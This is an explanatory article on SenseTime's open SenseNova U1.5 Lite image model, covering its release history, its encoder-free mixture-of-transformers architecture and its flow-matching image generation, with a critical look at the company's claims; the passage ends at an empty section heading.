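# SenseNova U1.5 Lite, SenseTime's open model for understanding, generating and editing images

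## What SenseTime released in August 2026

SenseNova U1.5 Lite (U1.5 for short) is an AI model from SenseTime, a Chinese company listed in Hong Kong. It takes text and images as input and produces text, images or a mixture of the two. A user can ask it questions about a photograph, have it draw a poster from a written description, or have it recolour someone's jacket in an existing picture. SenseTime announced the model on 21 August 2026, and anyone can download its files. Its largest square images are 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. The company advertises this as "native 4K", meaning that the model produces images at that size directly, without a second program to enlarge them.

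U1.5 is a single network that works directly on pixels and words, a design SenseTime calls NEO-unify. Most other systems that both understand and generate images combine several separately trained networks.

### Some terms

A parameter is a number, usually 16 or 32 bits long, that starts out random and is repeatedly adjusted during training, according to the University of New Mexico's *AI Literacy Faculty Fellows* page. A network is a very large collection of parameters, or weights, plus the rules for multiplying and adding them.

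Software splits the input into tokens before a network processes it. A text token is a word or part of a word. In U1.5, an image token (also called a visual token) covers a patch of 32 by 32 pixels, so a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel image becomes 1,024 tokens and a 4,096 by 4,096 pixel image becomes 16,384. The network represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers.

The network is a transformer, a stack of layers with the same structure. U1.5 has 42 layers, according to *SenseNova-U1.5* (2026), the technical report that SenseTime published in September. Each layer begins with attention. For each token, the layer calculates how relevant each of the other available tokens is, then adds a blend of their vectors, weighted by relevance, to the token's own. This lets the word "red" in "a red cup on a blue table" affect the cup and not the table. Another set of weights then processes each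 vector separately, and the result goes to the next layer. To write text, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

Image generation usually works differently, starting from noise. In training, developers mix pictures with varying amounts of random noise, and the network learns to predict the clean picture from the noisy one. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, has the network predict a clean image that fits the prompt, moves the noisy image slightly towards that prediction, and repeats. The early steps settle the broad composition, and the later ones settle the detail. The default for U1.5 is 50 steps, according to *SenseNova-U1*, part of the documentation for DiffSynth-Studio, an open-source toolkit that runs the model.

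### The usual arrangement, and SenseTime's case against it

In a conventional system, a separately trained network called a vision encoder first turns the user's picture into features, which are vectors that capture what is in the picture (a dog, a street sign) but tend to drop exact colours and textures. A small adapter converts the features into vectors that a language model can process along with the words of the user's question, and the language model writes the answer.

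The standard component for generating images is a variational autoencoder, or VAE. One half of this network compresses an image into a much smaller grid of numbers, and the other half restores an image from that grid. The generator removes noise from the grid rather than from the pixels, because this takes far less computation. The VAE's second half then turns the finished grid into a picture. A system that both understands and generates images may therefore contain a vision encoder, an adapter, a language model, a generator and a VAE. For editing, the source picture often has to go in twice, through the encoder for its content and through the VAE for its appearance.

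SenseTime mainly objects that the encoder and the VAE describe the same picture in two incompatible ways. *SenseNova-U1.5* argues that one description serves meaning and the other serves pixel accuracy, which limits how closely a system can coordinate looking, reasoning and drawing. The earlier technical report, *SenseNova-U1* (2026), by Haiwen Diao, Penghao Wu, Hanming Deng and colleagues, traces the split to the two components' different objectives and training pipelines. In its press announcement of U1, SenseTime added that every handover takes time and loses information, and that developers then make up for the loss with more parameters.

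The announcement also compared the usual system to a workflow in which one component converts the picture into text for the next. Shao (2026) repeated a version of this comparison for general readers in *SenseTime unveils AI model for rapid image-text processing*. The comparison is less precise than the technical argument, because a vision encoder normally passes a language model a set of vectors, which can hold much more information than a written description.

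These arguments are SenseTime's own, and there are points against them. *SenseNova-U1.5* acknowledges that the separate arrangement is effective, and a VAE saves an enormous amount of computation. SenseTime's early evidence also did not show that a VAE loses more of a picture than its own design does. In *NEO-unify*, the blog post that introduced the design, SenseTime tested how well a prototype of 2 billion parameters could rebuild photographs from a standard collection after an initial 90,000 training steps. The prototype scored 31.56 on PSNR, a measure of pixel accuracy on which higher is better, while the VAE of Flux, a widely used image generator, scored 32.65. SenseTime took this as a sign that a network can keep fine detail without a VAE, which seems fair, but this is a weaker claim than saying that VAEs are what holds image models back.

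Other developers have taken a similar approach. *SenseNova-U1.5* names Fuyu-8B and Gemma4-12B, which only read images, as other models that work without a separate encoder. *SenseNova-U1* cites Tuna-2, which both reads and generates images, as further evidence that working on pixels can match working on a compressed code.

### From NEO to U1.6

The first model in the line was NEO, which Diao and colleagues described in an October 2025 paper. NEO could answer questions about images without a vision encoder, but it could not generate them. In its 2025 results, SenseTime (2026) said it released NEO publicly in December 2025 and claimed that the model matched others of similar size with a tenth of the training data and computing power.

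On 5 March 2026 SenseTime and Nanyang Technological University in Singapore published the NEO-unify post, which added image generation to the design and summed it up as "No VE! No VAE!" (VE is the vision encoder). The post came with nothing to download. Weights followed with SenseNova U1, which its developers began training from NEO's weights. The model card, a documentation page that SenseTime's SenseNova (2026) team published with the files, dates the first U1 weights to 27 April and the technical report to 10 May. The press announcement came on 28 April.

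SenseTime next released an unfinished version of U1.5, called the Preview. *SenseNova-U1.5 Preview*, a news item on ComfyUI Wiki, reported it on 31 July. The site covers ComfyUI, a popular program for running image models. SenseTime announced the Preview on 3 August, according to 钟 (2026), in *商汤开源SenseNova U1.5-Lite-Preview*, on the Chinese technology site IT168. The Preview could already make 4K images and had the new pixel decoder, the last layers of the network, which turn visual tokens back into pixels.

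The weights for the full release were available by 19 August, when ComfyUI Wiki's *SenseNova-U1.5 Full Release* linked to them. SenseTime officially announced the release on 21 August. The portal Phoenix reported the announcement that day in 凤凰网科技's *商汤开源SenseNova U1.5 Lite* (2026), as did the business news service Yicai in 第一财经's *商汤科技发布SenseNova U1.5 Lite正式版* (2026). In April and July, SenseTime also released the files one or more days before the press release, which explains most of the small disagreements over dates in coverage of these models.

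SenseTime kept the Preview's architecture for the full release but changed the training. According to ComfyUI Wiki, SenseTime trained separate experts for text and infographics, for aesthetics and for editing, then distilled them back into one model, so users still run a single network. The September technical report covers the full release. Much of the architecture it describes carries over from U1, but its figures for size, training and test results are specific to U1.5.

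SenseTime released a newer model in the series, U1.6, on 24 November 2026, according to IT之家, a Chinese technology news site. U1.6 can check its first draft against the prompt and produce a corrected version.

### What "Lite" and "8B-MoT" mean

The press calls the August model SenseNova U1.5 Lite. Download sites list it as SenseNova-U1.5-8B-MoT, and the July version has the same name with "Preview" at the end.

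SenseTime first used "Lite" in April, when it gave the name "U1 Lite" to a series of small open models and promised larger ones later. The series consisted of 8B-MoT, in which every token uses all the weights of its half of the network, and A3B-MoT, in which each token uses only about 3 billion of a larger number of parameters. For U1.5, the technical report describes only an 8B-MoT model. 钟 reported that U1 Pro, a product for professional users, was in invitation-only testing in early August, so "Lite" also distinguishes the open model from the commercial one. For U1.6, however, the Hong Kong financial news service etnet (經濟通), in *【ＡＩ】商湯(00020)發布及開源圖像生成模型SenseNova U1.6，引入自修正功能增文字準確性* (2026), applied "Lite" to the version that SenseTime runs on its own servers and sells access to.

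"MoT" stands for mixture of transformers. Each of the 42 layers has two sets of weights, one for the understanding branch, which processes text and finished images, and one for the generation branch, which processes images that still contain noise. Tokens from both branches go through the same attention operation.

This is also why "8B" is misleading. It is the size of one branch, but TechNode, an English-language site on Chinese technology, and the Chinese reports used it for the whole model. *SenseNova-U1.5* gives 8.2 billion parameters for understanding and another 8.2 billion for generation, or 16.4 billion together. DiffSynth-Studio puts the whole model at about 17.5 billion. Most of the difference is probably in the layers that handle vocabulary. The layer that converts vectors into words has about 0.6 billion parameters by DiffSynth-Studio's count, and a table of the same size for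 converting words into vectors at the input would account for nearly all the rest.

At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the model's 17.5 billion parameters take up 35 gigabytes of memory, about twice what a reader would expect from "8B". The technical report's tables of image-generation results count only the component that generates images, for U1.5 and its rivals alike. They therefore list U1.5 at 8B and Qwen-Image, an open image generator from Alibaba, at 20B, although both full downloads are larger.

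### The six improvements SenseTime claims

The model card for U1.5, from the SenseNova team, puts the model under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and claims six improvements that users should notice:

- Better-looking images, with improved composition and colour harmony, more realistic materials, more natural light and finer local detail.
- More legible Chinese and English text inside images, and a clearer order of information in posters, infographics and other designs full of text.
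- More efficient generation at native 4K, with an overall structure that holds together at that size.
- More reliable editing. The subject should stay recognisable and the rest of the picture unchanged when the user replaces an object, inserts one, alters some text or combines several source pictures.
- Closer adherence to complicated instructions, such as a request that fixes the number of objects, their positions, the layout and the style all at once.
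- More precise control over where things happen, through boxes or marks that the user draws on the picture and through one or more reference images. The official ComfyUI add-on accepts up to ten of these, according to ComfyUI Wiki.

According to August coverage by 凤凰网科技, U1.5 can follow prompts of 3,000 to 4,000 characters, whereas most open models tend to break down somewhere above 1,000.

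## How pixels and words share one network

U1.5 still has to turn a picture into tokens, but it does this with two small layers instead of a separately trained vision encoder. All later processing happens in the same 42 layers that handle the words.

### From pixels to tokens

Both small layers are convolutions, which apply the same weights to one block of neighbouring values after another. A convolution's stride is the distance from one block to the next. The first layer has a stride of 16 pixels, and the second has a stride of 2 on the grid the first produces, so together they yield one token for every 32 by 32 pixels. SenseTime introduced this arrangement in NEO, used it again in U1 and, according to *SenseNova-U1.5*, kept it for U1.5.

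*From Pixels to Words* (Diao, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives NEO's version of the calculation as Conv2(GELU(Conv1(image)) + PE). GELU is a function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. PE is a fixed pattern of sines and cosines that marks each block's row and column.

For a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, the first convolution produces a grid of 128 by 128 vectors. The second merges each two-by-two group into one vector, leaving a grid of 64 by 64, or 4,096 tokens. The program puts a special marker before the first token and another after the last, and places the picture in the same sequence as the words. Noisy images go through layers of the same design but probably with their own weights, because *SenseNova-U1* lists patch-encoding layers as part of the generation branch.

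A patch of 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each contains 3,072 numbers, and a U1.5 token contains 4,096, so the token has room for the whole patch. SenseTime's compression ratio of 32 is the factor by which each side of the grid shrinks, not a measure of how much information is lost. The token may still lose some pixel detail, because it also has to represent what the patch means and nothing in training forces it to preserve every pixel.

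The extra room may not matter much, either. In U1's other version, A3B-MoT, a token holds only 2,048 numbers, fewer than its patch. On ImgEdit, a test of image editing, *SenseNova-U1* reports scores of 3.91 for that version and 3.90 for the 8B version. This is only indirect evidence, because ImgEdit does not measure pixel accuracy and the two versions differ in other ways.

The main benefit of large patches is a shorter token sequence. The VAE in the image generator FLUX.1-dev shrinks each side of a picture by a factor of 8, so a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels becomes a grid of 65,536 positions. Generators commonly pack each two-by-two block of positions into one token, which gives 16,384 tokens, four times as many as U1.5 needs. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so four times as many tokens require sixteen times as many comparisons. U1.5 reaches 16,384 tokens only at 4,096 by 4,096 pixels.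 The drawback is that its pixel decoder has to recover 3,072 pixel values from each token.

The two ends of the network appear to take little of the running time when U1.5 draws a picture. zerogpu-hacking's *AOTInductor packages for SenseNova-U1.5-8B-MoT*, a set of files that outside developers used to make U1.5 run faster, includes timings for a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels. The 42 layers took 94.9% of the running time, the output layers took 0.7%, and a component labelled "ViT", presumably the patch encoder, took 2.5%.

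### Telling the network where things are

For attention, each layer computes three vectors for every token: a query, a key and a value. The layer multiplies one token's query with another token's key to get the relevance score, and uses these scores to blend the values. This calculation doesn't depend on token order, so without further information, "the dog chases the man" and "the man chases the dog" would look the same.

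SenseTime encodes the order of tokens with rotary position embedding, a standard method in language models that rotates the queries and keys. The layer treats the numbers in each vector as pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. When it multiplies a query with a key, the result depends on the distance between their positions. Language models usually represent a position as a single number, but SenseTime uses three: time (T), height (H) and width (W).

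Text tokens use only the time index, T. In a prompt of five tokens, T runs from 0 to 4, while H and W stay at zero. If a picture follows, all its tokens share one value of T, which continues from the text, and H and W give each token's row and column. A second picture gets a new T, but its rows and columns start again at zero.

The top left corner of every picture therefore has the same H and W. Diao and colleagues chose this to strengthen the connection between matching regions, which should help with editing, where most of the picture has to stay in place. The scheme also stops a long text from raising a picture's row and column numbers.

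U1.5 divides the 128 numbers in each query and key into 64 for time, 32 for height and 32 for width. *SenseNova-U1* sets the constant that controls rotation speed to 5,000,000 for time and 10,000 for height and width. A larger constant gives slower rotations, which help distinguish positions that are very far apart, as in a long document. An image grid is small by comparison, with 128 rows even at 4,096 by 4,096 pixels.

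NEO kept the language model's existing numbers for time and added new ones for height and width, which made each layer about 10% larger. For U1, SenseTime avoided the extra parameters by reassigning some of the existing numbers to height and width. Performance dropped at first, so the developers retrained only the attention layers until the model was as accurate as before.

### One layer, two sets of weights

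U1.5 has the same basic dimensions as the 8B version of U1:

| | U1.5 and U1 8B-MoT | U1 A3B-MoT |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels per visual token | 32 × 32 | 32 × 32 |
| Layers | 42 | 48 |
| Numbers per token | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| Query heads | 32 | 32 |
| Key and value heads | 8 | 4 |
| Numbers per head (T / H / W) | 64 / 32 / 32 | 64 / 32 / 32 |
| Parameters, understanding branch | 8.2 billion | 30 billion |
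| Parameters, generation branch | 8.2 billion | 8.2 billion |

A head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side, each with its own queries. One head may link an adjective to its noun while another links neighbouring patches of sky. In U1.5, four query heads share each key and value head, so the program stores a quarter as many keys and values.

The number of layers comes from NEO, whose larger version put six new layers, called the Pre-Buffer, in front of the 36 layers of Qwen3-8B, a language model from Alibaba. The Pre-Buffer was meant to bring pixels and words into a common form before they reached the layers already trained on language. Diao and colleagues kept the inherited language weights fixed while training the Pre-Buffer, then trained all the layers together as one network. U1.5 still has a Pre-Buffer, and its developers also started from Qwen3 weights.

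Inside a layer, a token of either branch goes through these steps:

1. The layer computes the token's query, key and value with the weights of the token's own branch.
2. Attention compares the query with the keys of all the tokens it may use, from either branch, and blends their values.
3. The layer processes the result with further weights from the token's own branch and passes it to the next layer.

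Each token's type determines which branch processes it, so the network doesn't have to learn the routing. Because each token goes through only one branch's weights, the computation per token is that of an 8B model, although generating an image requires both sets of weights.

The branches interact only through attention, so the model has to learn in training to make queries from one branch give sensible scores with keys from the other. SenseTime argues that understanding and generating images call for different computations, so each gets its own weights, while the generation branch can still use the understanding branch's representations at every layer. In a more conventional generator, a text encoder supplies a single final set of vectors.

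### Which tokens can use which

A mask determines which pairs of tokens the attention calculation skips. *SenseNova-U1.5* describes the same masking rules as the U1 report. A word can use itself and whatever came before it. Tokens in a finished image can use one another, plus anything earlier in the sequence. Tokens in a noisy image can also use one another, plus all the words and finished images before them. No word or finished image can use a noisy token.

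Suppose a user supplies a photograph and asks for a change to it. For simplicity, the table uses two tokens each for the photograph (R1 and R2), the instruction (P1 and P2) and the new, still noisy picture (N1 and N2). Each row shows which tokens the token on the left can use.

| | R1 | R2 | P1 | P2 | N1 | N2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
| R2 | yes | yes | no | no | no | no |
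| P1 | yes | yes | yes | no | no | no |
| P2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| N1 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| N2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

R1 can use R2 although R2 comes later, because a picture has no natural reading order. P1 cannot use P2, because the model writes text one token at a time and, during training, must not have access to the words it is learning to predict. Because the photograph comes before the instruction, the vector for "jacket" in the instruction can use information about the jacket in the photograph. If the instruction came first, information could flow only from the words to the photograph.

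As the bottom right of the table shows, every part of the new picture can adjust to every other part at each step. The top right is empty, which keeps noise out of the vectors that the model uses for understanding. A finished picture therefore has to enter the sequence again as a clean image before the model can write about it.

### Why the prompt needs only one pass

Because the words cannot use the noisy tokens, the program also avoids recomputing the words' keys and values at each of the 50 drawing steps. The noisy tokens change at every step, but the words do not, so their keys and values at layer 20, for example, are the same in step 50 as in step 1.

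According to DiffSynth-Studio's documentation page, *SenseNova-U1*, U1.5's understanding branch processes the prompt once, and the program caches the resulting keys and values from every layer. At each drawing step, only the noisy tokens go through the layers, using the generation branch's weights, and attention takes the prompt's keys and values from the cache.

zerogpu-hacking ran U1.5 in this way with 4,096 image tokens and a cached prompt of 265 tokens. For each token, the cache holds a key and a value of 128 numbers for each of 8 heads in 42 layers, or about 86,000 numbers. At two bytes each, the 265 tokens take up some 46 megabytes.

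The cache saves little computation for a short prompt, since 265 tokens are only 6% of the sequence. It saves much more in editing. If the source photograph and the new picture are both 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, 50 steps without a cache would send 8,192 image tokens through the network each time, about 410,000 in all. With the cache, the photograph's 4,096 tokens go through once and the new picture's 4,096 noisy tokens go through 50 times, for a total of about 209,000. The network still has to compare the new picture with the photograph at every step, so the total computation does not quite halve. *SenseNova-U1* reports that creating and editing images have similar running characteristics for this reason.

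The same feature lets SenseTime run the two halves of U1 in separate programs, even on separate groups of graphics processors, and pass the cache from one to the other. During training, the branches form a single network, and corrections can flow through the shared attention from the generation branch back to the understanding branch. But when the finished model draws a picture from a prompt, the understanding branch supplies its keys and values to the generation branch and takes no further part.

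### How near is "near-lossless"?

SenseTime calls the way images enter and leave the network "near-lossless". The evidence is the early test in which the NEO-unify prototype rebuilt photographs of everyday scenes from MS-COCO 2017. The developers froze the prototype's understanding branch, so training could no longer change it, and the generation branch had to rebuild each photograph from the frozen branch's representation of it.

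The developers used two measures. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, converts the average squared difference between corresponding pixels to a logarithmic scale on which higher is better. SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two pictures by brightness, contrast and the pattern of light and dark, with a score of 1 for a perfect copy.

| Images 512 pixels in size | PSNR | SSIM |
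|---|---|---|
| NEO-unify (2B) | 31.56 | 0.85 |
| FLUX.1-dev VAE | 31.56 | 0.93 |

A PSNR of 31.56 corresponds to a typical error of about 7 in each colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The two systems are equal on this measure, but NEO-unify falls 0.15 short of a perfect SSIM and the VAE falls 0.07 short. This means NEO-unify did more damage to local patterns with the same amount of pixel error. Blurred texture, softened edges or small breaks between patches would all have this effect, but the two scores can't show which occurred. The difference might be hard to see in a portrait against a plain wall, but it would matter more for fabric, foliage or small print.

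In the March post, SenseTime gave the VAE's PSNR as 32.65 and its SSIM as 0.91. *SenseNova-U1*, two months later, reports different values for both without explaining the change. NEO-unify's figures stayed the same. In both comparisons, NEO-unify comes close to the VAE but does not beat it.

The test probably understates what the design can do. NEO-unify was still early in its training, and if it kept the dimensions of the small Qwen3 model that NEO's 2B version used, its tokens had 2,048 numbers, half as many as U1.5's. Also, when a detail is missing, the frozen branch may have lost it or the generation branch may have failed to draw it, so the result is a lower limit on what the tokens retain.

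An editing test with the same frozen branch supports the same conclusion. The prototype received the source picture only through the understanding branch and scored 3.32 on ImgEdit after 60,000 steps on public data. U1's 8B version later reached 3.90. So the understanding branch keeps enough of a picture's appearance for editing, and the network does not need a second copy from a VAE. "Near-lossless" still seems generous for an SSIM of 0.85. *SenseNova-U1.5* repeats the phrase without a new reconstruction test, although U1.5 has a different pixel decoder that could raise or lower the score.

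### Do reading and drawing get in each other's way?

Training one network for two jobs can make it worse at both, because a correction that helps one may harm the other. To check for this in U1, SenseTime took separately trained understanding and generation branches, trained them together on mixed data and tracked test scores for both skills. Understanding stayed stable while generation improved quickly, and *SenseNova-U1* concludes that the two develop together with "minimal intrinsic conflict".

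The experiment supports the claim that joint training did not severely damage the model's ability to understand images. It does not establish that understanding and generation help each other, because the report describes no control in which each branch continued training alone on the same data. It also does not compare separate weights with shared ones, so it can't show how much of the stability comes from the mixture of transformers. The training recipe helped protect understanding too, since the understanding branch was already capable before joint training. In U1's joint stage, a third of the data was for understanding, and text errors counted for a tenth as much as image errors, which limited the pressure on the branch to change.

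SenseTime gave U1.5 far more training in drawing, so its scores on understanding images offer a rough check on the claim that there is little interference. Its score on MMMU, a set of university-level questions with images, fell from 74.78 to 73.86, while its score on OCRBench, which tests reading text in images, rose from 82.10 to 82.46. These small changes are consistent with the claim, but the comparison is not controlled because SenseTime also changed the data and the decoder.

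### What other models add

Other groups have adopted parts of the same design. *PixelUMM* (2026) presents a model that combines shared attention with separate weights for understanding and generation, works directly on pixels, and handles both video and still images. The survey *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers* (2026) treats such models as a distinct branch of the field. It describes their main novelty as removing the fixed compressor on the generation side, which allows training to shape the whole path from words to pixels.

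The most useful outside test comes from *Tuna-2* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Meta and two universities. They built two models on the same 7-billion-parameter language model, both without a VAE. Tuna-R kept SigLIP 2, a pretrained vision encoder, while the Tuna-2 model replaced it with simple patch layers. Tuna-2's patches measure 16 by 16 pixels, so it needs four times as many tokens as U1.5 for the same picture. The researchers trained both models on image captions and image generation, then on instructions and editing.

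Tuna-R learned faster at first, but by the end Tuna-2 was ahead on nine of twelve tests of image understanding, level on one and slightly behind on two. Its lead was clearest on tests that depend on small details. It scored 81.7 against Tuna-R's 77.8 on CountBench, which tests counting objects, and 59.2 against 57.6 on V*, which tests finding small things in large pictures. On MMMU, where general knowledge matters more, it trailed 50.7 to 51.1. Liu and colleagues found the two competitive at generating images. SenseTime has published no comparison as well controlled for its own models, but these results support its decision to drop the vision encoder.

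The case against the VAE is weaker. In the results table of *SenseNova-U1.5*, the original Tuna, which has a VAE, scores 0.90 on GenEval, a test of whether a picture contains the right objects in the right numbers, colours and places. Tuna-2, which has no VAE, scores 0.87. The two models also differ in other ways, so the VAE may not explain the gap. U1.5 has no VAE either and scores 0.92, so a model can do well without one.

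Size and training data may matter more than any of these choices. BAGEL, an open model that keeps both a vision encoder and a VAE, scored 55.3 on MMMU in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, well above either of their new models, though they list it at twice the size. In SenseTime's own comparison, NEO-unify scored higher than BAGEL with fewer training tokens. The two models had different starting points and data, so it is hard to say how much of that lead comes from working on pixels.

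## How an image is made from noise

U1.5 makes pictures by flow matching, in which the network's prediction sets the direction from noise to a clean picture. SenseTime's *SenseNova-U1* gives the mathematics for U1. U1.5 appears to use the same method, because DiffSynth-Studio's documentation for U1.5, also titled *SenseNova-U1*, describes flow matching on pixels with the same default settings.

### One training step

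Each training example starts with a clean picture. Let x be one of its colour values (a pixel has three). The program draws a random number ε from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, picks a time t between 0 and 1, and mixes the two:

z = t·x + (1 − t)·σ·ε

The noise scale, σ, depends on the size of the picture. At t = 0, z is pure noise, and at t = 1 it is the clean picture. The network processes the noisy picture together with the prompt and predicts the clean value, x̂. The program then converts this prediction to a velocity:

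v = (x̂ − z) / (1 − t)

The velocity is the rate at which z would have to change to reach x̂ by t = 1. The target velocity comes from the same formula with the true value x in place of x̂. Substituting the mixture for z gives:

(x − z) / (1 − t) = (x − t·x − (1 − t)·σ·ε) / (1 − t) = x − σ·ε

The target velocity is the clean value minus the scaled noise. It does not depend on t, so each training example moves from noise to picture in a straight line at constant speed. The loss, which training is meant to reduce, is the squared difference between the predicted and target velocities, averaged over the whole picture.

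Take a single colour value of x = 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, in a picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, for which σ is 8. Suppose that ε = 0.2, t = 0.75 and the network predicts 0.52:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy value | 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 8 × 0.2 | 0.775 |
| Target velocity | 0.5 − 8 × 0.2 | −1.1 |
| Predicted velocity | (0.52 − 0.775) / 0.25 | −1.02 |
| Loss | (−1.02 + 1.1)² | 0.0064 |

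The prediction was off by 0.02, but the velocity was off by 0.08, because the conversion divides by 0.25. In general, the loss is the squared error in the clean picture multiplied by 1/(1 − t)². The same error of 0.02 would give a loss of 0.0004 at t = 0 and 0.16 at t = 0.95. *HyperDiT* (2026) points out that this setup penalises even tiny pixel errors heavily when the picture is almost clean.

U1's training rarely reached that point. SenseTime drew t from a distribution in which about two thirds of the values fall between 0.17 and 0.5. Lukovnikov, Müller and Fischer (2026) calculated in *Just Image Transformers with Late-Stage Pixel Refinement* that t exceeds 0.95 only about 1.4 times in a million under the same distribution.

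### Why the network predicts the clean picture

U1 follows JiT ("Just image Transformers"), a model by two MIT researchers, in predicting the clean image rather than the noise or the velocity. Given z and t, any one of the three determines the other two, but the researchers found that the choice matters a great deal for large patches of raw pixels.

Li and He (2025), in *Back to Basics*, trained the same kind of transformer to predict each of the three, using the velocity loss every time. They measured the results by FID, which is lower, and better, when the statistics of generated pictures are closer to those of real ones.

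| Network predicts | FID, patches of 4 × 4 pixels | FID, patches of 16 × 16 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Clean picture | 3.55 | 8.62 |
| Velocity | 3.46 | 96.53 |
| Noise | 3.63 | 372.38 |

The three prediction targets performed almost the same with small patches. With large patches, only predicting the clean picture worked, and changing the loss or the amount of noise did not make the other two work.

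Li and He explain this with the manifold assumption, the idea that real pictures make up a tiny, structured part of all possible combinations of pixels. Neighbouring pixels tend to match and edges tend to continue, so a network can describe a patch with far fewer numbers than the patch has pixel values. Noise has no such structure, so a network that predicts the noise or the velocity has to carry a separate random number for every colour value through all its layers. This isn't necessary when predicting the clean picture, because the network can discard the noise.

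JiT also worked with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the size U1.5 uses. On 512-by-512-pixel images, its FID ranged from 4.02 for the smallest version to 1.78 for the largest, although even the largest used only 1,664 numbers per token for the 3,072 values in a patch. U1.5 has at least as many numbers per token as values per patch, but that alone might not make velocity prediction work, since the network that failed with 16-pixel patches had exactly as many.

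In *What kills v-prediction?*, Luo, Huang and Yao (2026) consider the manifold explanation incomplete, because when several clean pictures are possible, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, which may not look like a real picture. They attribute the advantage of predicting clean pictures to the conversion formula, which takes the noise directly from z, outside the network, so the network doesn't have to carry the noise to its output.

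To test this, the researchers limited both the pictures and the noise to the 128 directions in which patches vary most. Velocity prediction then worked slightly better than clean-picture prediction, with an FID of 33.99 against 35.01. With all 768 directions, velocity prediction failed again, scoring 149.07 against 40.39 for clean-picture prediction. These scores are high partly because the researchers switched off guidance. They then gave the last layers of a new model direct access to the noisy picture. This let velocity prediction work with all 768 directions, and the model beat JiT at all three model sizes tested, with an FID of 3.01 against 3.66 at the smallest and 1.79 against 1.86 at the largest.

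Velocity prediction can therefore work on raw pixels if the architecture supplies the noisy picture where it is needed. According to the code of vLLM, an open-source project for running large models, the pixel decoder in the SenseNova models receives only the finished tokens. That makes predicting the clean picture the sensible choice.

The choice of target may matter less as models grow. Mukhopadhyay, Mai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the design space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers*, let a network learn its own mixture of the two targets, and larger networks learned mixtures closer to velocity. The benefit was small, though, with FID improving only from 1.82 to 1.81 on a network of JiT's second-largest size.

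### Larger pictures need stronger noise

Suppose the program adds noise of the same strength to two copies of a photograph, one 256 pixels wide and the other 2,048. Shrinking the large copy to 256 pixels averages each block of 8 by 8 pixels into one. The 64 pixels in a block had nearly the same colour before the noise was added, so averaging preserves the picture. Their noise is independent and mostly cancels out, falling by a factor of √64, or 8, so the shrunken copy looks much cleaner than the small one.

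A network can average neighbouring pixels too. With weak noise on a large picture, it could almost always recover the overall composition from the input, and it would get little practice at creating one. U1 therefore increases the noise with the number of tokens, N:

σ = √(N / 64)

| Picture size in pixels | Tokens | σ |
|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 64 | 1 |
| 512 × 512 | 256 | 2 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,024 | 4 |
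| 2,048 × 2,048 | 4,096 | 8 |
| 2,720 × 1,536 | 4,080 | 7.98 |

For square pictures, σ is the width in pixels divided by 256, the same rule that Li and He used for JiT. If applied unchanged at 4,096 by 4,096 pixels, the rule would give a σ of 16.

Under the rule, the noise that remains after shrinking the picture to a fixed size stays constant. *SenseNova-U1* says that the rule keeps the noise energy per token roughly constant, but this does not fit the formula. Every token covers the same number of pixels, so raising σ from 1 to 8 multiplies the noise energy per token by 64.

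Because σ varies, the network needs it as an input. A small set of layers turns σ into a vector, another does the same for t, and the program adds both vectors to every noisy token. Without σ, the network could easily treat a large picture late in the process like a small one at an earlier stage. Even at t = 0.75, the noise in a 2,048-pixel picture has a standard deviation of 2, while colour values only range from −1 to 1.

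### From noise to picture in 50 steps

For a new picture of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels, the program draws about 12.6 million random numbers, one for each colour value, and multiplies them by 8. The rest of the process is not random, so the same seed (the number that fixes the random draw) and the same settings should produce the same picture.

At each step, the program converts the network's prediction to a velocity, as in training, and moves every colour value by that velocity times the length of the step:

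new z = z + (new t − t)·v

This is Euler's method, the simplest way to follow a velocity numerically.

The program can't just keep the first prediction, because it would be a blur. Pure noise contains no information about the picture, so the network's best prediction is an average of all the pictures that fit the prompt. If a cat could be on the left or the right, the average has a faint smudge on both sides. As the noisy picture takes shape, fewer possibilities remain and the predictions get sharper. Lukovnikov and colleagues found that the predictions of JiT's smallest version were still smooth at t = 0.5.

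U1.5's default schedule puts most of its steps in this early, uncertain part. A "timestep shift" of 3.0 sets 1 − t to 3s / (1 + 2s) instead of s, where s is the share of steps remaining. After 25 of the 50 steps, s is 0.5 and 1 − t is 0.75, so t is only 0.25.

| Step | t before the step | Share of the way moved towards the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.7% |
| 26 | 0.25 | 2.0% |
| 41 | 0.57 | 7.4% |
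| 46 | 0.75 | 17% |
| 50 | 0.94 | 100% |

The colour value from the training example, z = 0.775, would be at step 46. If the model predicts 0.52, that step moves the value to 0.731. Step 47 starts from there with a new prediction.

The last step always ends at the prediction itself. vLLM's code never lets 1 − t fall below 0.02 in the velocity formula, to avoid dividing by almost zero. This limit has no effect with 50 steps, because 1 − t is still 0.058 before the last one. In JiT, which uses evenly spaced steps, a limit of 0.05 leaves some noise in the finished picture. This noise improves JiT's FID, so a slightly better FID doesn't always mean a cleaner picture. When Lukovnikov and colleagues removed the limit, the FID of JiT's smallest version worsened from 3.64 to 5.43, and adding random noise to the finished pictures brought it back to 3.81.

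The end of the schedule may be a weak point. The last step starts at t = 0.94, but under U1's training distribution, fewer than one example in 200,000 has a value that high. Lukovnikov and colleagues think a model refines individual pixels in this range, and they covered it more evenly in a second round of training. SenseTime's later training of U1.5 may also compensate for the scarcity of these examples.

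### Making the prompt count for more

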